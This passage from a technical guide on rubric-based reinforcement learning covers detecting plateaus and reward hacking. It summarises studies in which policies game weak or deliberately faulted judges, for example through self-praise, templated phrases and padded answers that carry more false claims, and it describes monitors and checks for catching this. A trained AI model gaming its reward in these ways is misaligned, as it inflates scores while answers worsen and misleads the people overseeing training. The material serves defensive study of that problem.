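| 170 | 0.738 | 0.020 | 0.036 | Rising |
| 180 | 0.734 | 0.012 | 0.028 | Plateau, first check |
| 190 | 0.736 | 0.008 | 0.024 | Plateau, second check |

The trainer rightly ignored a dip in the score at step 160, but pauses the run at step 190. The upper bound has now ruled out a worthwhile gain at the current rate, so noise does not explain the levelling off. A stronger model scores 0.88 on the same criteria, so there is plenty of room to improve. Scores for missed doses, side effects and drug interactions have all risen slightly since step 140, so large gains and losses do not appear to be cancelling out.

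The training rollouts are more informative. At step 100, every rollout got the same reward in 12% of groups. By step 190, the share is 38%, mostly at full marks, and new rollouts confirm this. The reviser has been rewording criteria that the policy already meets. The trainer uses failures from the training rollouts to draft two harder criteria, one on when to call a doctor and one on what to do if the next dose is nearly due. Regrading saved answers with the new criteria breaks the ties in most of the tied groups, and a pharmacist agrees with the resulting order in most pairs.

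The trainer now runs two branches from step 190 for 50 steps. Under the old rubric, the policy's score rises from 0.736 to 0.739. Under the new one it rises to 0.773, a lead of 0.034. The SD between training runs was 0.005 in earlier repeats, and including it raises the standard error of the lead from 0.010 to about 0.012. The lower bound on the lead is then 0.014, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the estimated lead exceeds the smallest gain that matters. The trainer changes the rubric, continues from the new branch and restarts the plateau rule with a fresh window.

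If the lead had been 0.005, its upper bound would have been 0.025, below the smallest worthwhile gain of 0.03. With scores under the old rubric also flat and even the best-targeted change unable to produce a worthwhile gain, the trainer would have stopped training and used the final test set.

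## What a rising held-out score does not show about quality

In the branch test, the medicine policy trained on the new rubric reached a held-out score of 0.773, while the one trained on the old rubric reached 0.739. This 0.034 lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the answers may still be no better. A policy can raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Testing on new prompts alone does little to guard against this.

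A held-out score can rise without the answers getting better if the held-out judge has the same fault as the training judge. Suppose both judges count the phrase "follow the label" as an overdose warning. The policy learns in training to end its answers with that phrase, does the same on held-out prompts, and gets credit there too. A missing criterion has a similar effect. If the frozen criteria don't penalise false statements, a policy that adds three true facts and one false one to every answer will score higher on any set of prompts.

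The pattern is older than rubric-based training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with measuring it for learned reward models. As the policy kept optimising the learned reward, a separate "gold" reward rose and then fell.

### A judge that gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the trained model's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel and the training judge graded the same answers on the same criteria, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges.

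The policy trained with the weak judge kept getting higher scores from that judge on the test prompts almost until the end of training. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the new credit was undeserved. At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

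$$E(t) = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the new credits have a total weight of 50 and the panel unanimously rejects 20 of it, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

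Some new credits are noise, because the policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint. But noise affects the strong-judge runs too, and their rates didn't climb. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, matched the panel's. On 1,000 prompts, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% in its table). Assuming a paired SD of 0.20, that fall is about 2.4 standard errors, without correcting for picking the highest checkpoint. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

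Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, when it only implied the required point, or when it made a related remark instead of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. A trainer who uses a better held-out judge should therefore expect fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

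The panel can't reveal errors that all three of its members make. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. When compared with medical and science experts on other answers, the three scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weighs agreement on passes and on fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, which the panel was checking, did just as well on the same test, with a score of 80. Agreement rates and macro-F1 scores aren't directly comparable, but these results allow for many shared mistakes.

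### What two diverging curves can prove

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score the model on prompts from external benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

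The stronger judge could simply be harsher. To see why that wouldn't explain the result, write each judge's score as the true quality $Q$ plus that judge's bias:

$$S_{\text{training}}(t) = Q(t) + b_1 \qquad S_{\text{stronger}}(t) = Q(t) + b_2$$

If $b_1$ and $b_2$ stay constant, both scores change by exactly as much as $Q$ does, so one can't rise while the other falls. The size of the gap between the scores therefore means little, but if they diverge, at least one judge's bias changed during training.

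A training judge's average score can rise while a stronger judge's falls, even if the answers are no worse. Suppose true quality stays the same while the share of answers in a rigid template grows from 20% to 80%. If the training judge scores templated answers 20 points too high and the stronger judge scores them 10 points too low, the training judge's average rises by 12 points and the stronger judge's falls by 6. A bias that varies with style can therefore produce the same pattern as reward hacking, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't rule this out.

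Late in Yang and colleagues' science run, every answer from the ordinary policy hit the length limit. The stronger judge may have marked these answers down because their ends were missing, which is a real loss of quality, or because it is biased against long answers. The results for different kinds of criteria suggest a real loss. Compared with a policy that had declined less, the ordinary policy's pass rate was 14 points lower on criteria that require a comparison, but only 4 points lower on those that require an example. A general bias against long answers should have lowered both by similar amounts.

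A trainer can test for this bias by having a language model rewrite answers from an early checkpoint in the style of a late one, without changing their content. Both judges then mark the original and rewritten answers. If the stronger judge marks the rewrites lower by as much as its scores fell during training, style explains the fall. Somebody needs to check a sample of the rewrites, because a rewrite can easily add or lose a fact.

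The policy that declined less had trained with rubric dropout, the method the paper is named after. At each step, a random share of the criteria is left out of the reward, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. All rollouts in a group are scored with the same reduced rubric, and every evaluation uses the full one. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each judge marked as met at step 600.

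| Criteria left out at each step | Science, training judge | Science, stronger judge | Medical, training judge | Medical, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 46.0 | 87.7 | 48.7 |
| About 30% | 88.3 | 51.5 | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| About 50% | 88.3 | 53.4 | 87.1 | 52.3 |

A trainer who used the training judge to compare the science policies would have picked the one that the stronger judge ranked last, by more than 7 points. Each policy comes from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

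Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the policy with 50% dropout still lost 16 points from its peak. The two policies were much closer at their best checkpoints, scoring 31.2% and 31.5% on the medical benchmark and 67.5% and 69.8% on the science benchmark. A trainer who tracks a stronger judge's scores and stops near the peak would get much of the benefit without dropout.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differ most. Late in training, the stronger judge gave this method a medical score of 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. This was one run with a simplified version of the published method, but it adds to the doubts about choosing criteria by how much rollouts differ on them.

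### Faults planted on purpose

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows the true quality of the answers or exactly what is wrong with the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a judge with a known fault, added on purpose. Its system, CHERRL, adds a 0.5 bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer shows a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The rubric score without the bonus serves as the measure of quality, although it comes from a language model with faults of its own.

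They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each fault on two datasets, one for health conversations and one for instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the fault, starting after 68 to 478 steps. It was quickest to exploit faults that rewarded features good answers already tended to have, probably because training reinforced those features along with the good answers. Such features are hard to notice in a score because at first they become more common as quality improves.

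The results for the health runs show how a rising score can mislead.

| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No planted fault | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The third policy scored 1.6 points higher than the untrained model, but the same training without the fault would have gained 4.6 points. A held-out score can therefore rise even when hacking has already prevented most of the possible improvement, and only a comparison with a run without the fault can reveal this.

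Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers in pairs, barely reflected the first two faults. On the instruction-following data, the policy trained to praise itself scored higher than the clean one (10.5 against 8.5), even though it was almost 10 points worse on a strict test of following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's own judge favors the same features. An outside benchmark can share a judge's fault as easily as a held-out set can.

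The CHERRL experiments also tested ways of spotting the fault from training logs, without access to the clean score. An agent that compared early answers with late ones placed the start of hacking within 16 steps in five of the six runs, and was 82 steps late in the other. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted fault, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

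### When the criteria leave something out

To separate the effects of a faulty judge from those of an incomplete rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier judges compare the untrained model's answers with those of the policy trained under the strong judge. The judges did this once with the rubric's criteria and once with only the question, rating each answer for several qualities and overall.

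Judging with the rubric and judging without it both produced a majority winner on 432 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of these prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 82% when they didn't. A better judge can't fix this kind of disagreement, because the same judges gave both verdicts.

The ratings below, from 1 to 7, are the ones given without a rubric. The HealthBench columns come from the same policy.

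| Quality | Medical test prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Over this training, the policy's rubric score on HealthBench rose by almost half, from 0.212 to 0.308, while the overall rating fell slightly. By most standards, HealthBench is a well-made held-out measure, with new prompts and expert criteria that the policy never trained on.

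Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight in the training rubrics, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. The policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria that reward content and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on those that check for errors or forbid something. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The weight is more evenly split in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%, and the overall rating fell much less there.

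The explanation is plausible because listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. But the evidence is correlational and comes from only one training run per setting.

The judging without a rubric is also biased. Its instructions define factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer with twenty claims and four errors gets a lower rating than one with five claims and one error, even though a fifth of the claims are false in both. The policy's answers met more of the content criteria and contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so part of the fall in the factual correctness rating comes from length. Still, a user who acts on everything in an answer is worse off with four errors than with one.

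One remedy is to put more weight on flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. *RARE* gives it some support: replacement criteria that deducted marks for flaws led to a gain of 3.82 points over a fixed rubric, compared with 1.98 for those that rewarded desired qualities. For the held-out set, the trainer can freeze a few criteria about false statements, irrelevance and padding along with the rest. Criteria written in advance will still miss something, so some judgements should use no criteria.

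### A warning sign that needs no judge

The panel is expensive because three frontier models mark every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalisation gap, a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy writes with how it would write if given the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
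2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in its prompt, as an average log-probability per token.
3. Calculate the same for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\big]$$

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. This means each token is, on average, about two thirds as probable without the rubric. A gap near zero would mean that the policy is already about as likely to produce the answer without the rubric as with it.

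The comparison works because the answers written with the rubric in view are consistently good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers stayed below 0.40. So when the gap narrows, the ordinary answers are moving towards a good and fairly stable target.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed, while that judge's own score gave no reason to stop training.

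The gap can't detect a missing criterion, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing through the last checkpoint, but judges working without the rubric liked that policy's answers less than the untrained model's. The gap is therefore useful as a check on the training judge that takes little compute, but a trainer needs another way to find missing criteria. All of these runs used fixed rubrics. If the rubric changes during training, the trainer has to calculate the gap with the frozen criteria, or the target will change with every edit.

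### When one model writes the rubric and marks the test

In *RARE*, GPT-5.4 wrote the requests for scripts and the initial rubrics, revised the rubrics, and served as the examiner. Both policies in the main comparison trained on criteria from GPT-5.4, so matching its general preferences would help both. But the policy with the evolving rubric received new criteria from it throughout training, with 3,336 revisions across one set of runs. GPT-5.4's biases therefore had far more chances to shape that policy's scripts.

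The researchers checked the result with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 each compared the two policies' scripts for all 596 test requests, without being told which policy wrote which script. Because language models often favour an answer for its position, the researchers showed them every pair in both orders, and more than 80% of the preferences stayed the same when the order was reversed. For every type of video, both models preferred the scripts from the policy trained with the evolving rubric.

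The same method also beat a fixed rubric on two other text tasks, where models other than GPT-5.4 graded the outputs. The gains were small, at 0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 0.08 on a scale of 1 to 10, and each came from one seed. But GPT-5.4's grading preferences can't explain them.

Human readers provide the most independent check. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, 20 for each type of video, with each pair from a different source video. Three students judged each pair, without knowing which policy had written which script. At least two votes decided the outcome. The evolving rubric won 38 pairs and the fixed rubric 13, and the other nine were ties or had no majority. With those nine as half a win each, the preference score is

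$$\frac{38 + 0.5 \times 9}{60} = 70.8\%$$

The 95% interval runs from 60.0% to 80.8%. If readers had no preference, a split as uneven as 38 to 13 would occur less than once in a thousand times. The students agreed with each other fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71).

This is good evidence that people prefer these policies' scripts, and that GPT-5.4's dual role didn't create the whole advantage. But a preference score of 70.8% can't be converted into points on the test, so it doesn't confirm the size of the 3.82-point gain, which GPT-5.4 may still have exaggerated.

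The interval also accounts only for the choice of script pairs. All the scripts came from one training seed, and new runs might give a different score. The readers were students, who may not notice what a director or a camera crew would. They were told to consider how well a script met the request, held together, could be filmed and worked as drama. The test metrics use the same four categories, so the readers could easily have missed any quality that the metrics leave out. They also saw only scripts from final checkpoints, so the study did not test whether the score and the quality of the scripts diverged earlier in the run.

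Sixty pairs are enough to detect only a clear preference. If 15% of pairs end in a tie, 60 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of about 66%. Detecting a preference of 60% takes about 160 pairs.

### Why proxies are still worth having

The held-out score is still worth using, because the better measures are too slow and expensive to guide a run. The human study in *RARE* took 180 comparisons to check one difference at one point in training, and each comparison required reading two complete scripts. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks. For example, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step needs 20,480 training marks every 20 steps. Using the stronger judge to score 300 held-out answers once in that period would add about 29% to the marking cost, while using it for all the training marks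 would multiply that cost by 20.

Proxies are also often right. With the strong training judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together throughout Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The HealthBench score peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, even the weak judge's score moved in the right direction for roughly the first 240 steps. One Rubricon policy led another by about the same margin under three judges, and in *RARE* human readers agreed with the test about which policy was better.

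Most of these successes come from early in training or from comparing policies with similar faults. In the dropout experiment, the science policies had exploited the judge to different degrees, and the weak judge ranked them in the wrong order. The held-out score is least reliable late in a run, after the model has been optimised against one judge for a long time. This is also when the gains are smallest and the trainer most wants to know if they are real.

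### A schedule of checks

The checks that take the least effort can run at every evaluation, and those that take more work can be reserved for important decisions. The limits below are starting points for the medicine policy with 300 held-out prompts.

| Check | When | What to do | Result that needs investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Every 10 steps | Record the average length and the share of answers that hit the limit | Answers are a quarter longer than at step 0, or the limit cuts off more than a few |
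| Reference judge | Every 10 steps | Score the held-out answers with the training judge as well, and plot both curves | Over 50 steps, the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's falls or stays flat |
| Subgroup results | Every 50 steps | Break the score down by type of drug, type of question and criterion | The same group falls clearly at two successive checks |
| Blind pairwise comparison | Every 50 steps and after each branch test | Have a third model compare new answers with those from step 0 and from the last checkpoint that passed, in both orders and without the rubric | The older answers win at least half the time |
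| Human sample | Before a major rubric change becomes permanent, and at the end | Ask three people to judge each of 60 pairs, or 160 if a preference of 60% would matter | The interval includes 50% |

The subgroup check matters even when the total score looks good, because rubric edits can preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark while its judgements drift in another domain. Scores for small subgroups are noisy, so the table's criterion is two falls in a row.

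People who edit the rubric still shouldn't read held-out answers while the run continues. If the two judges diverge, the trainer can have both mark a few hundred training rollouts, then read those they disagree on most. These usually show quickly whether the training judge is giving credit for something the answer doesn't contain or the reference judge is reacting to a change in style.

Suppose the policy trained on the new rubric averages 240 words per answer, while the one trained on the old rubric averages 150. In the blind comparison, the new answers win only 48% of the time. The trainer can have both policies answer the held-out questions again in at most 150 words. If most of the new policy's 0.034 lead in held-out score remains, the new rubric taught it to choose better content. If the lead shrinks to 0.005, the policy had mostly learned to write longer answers, and the trainer should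 either return to the old branch or add a criterion against padding and test again.
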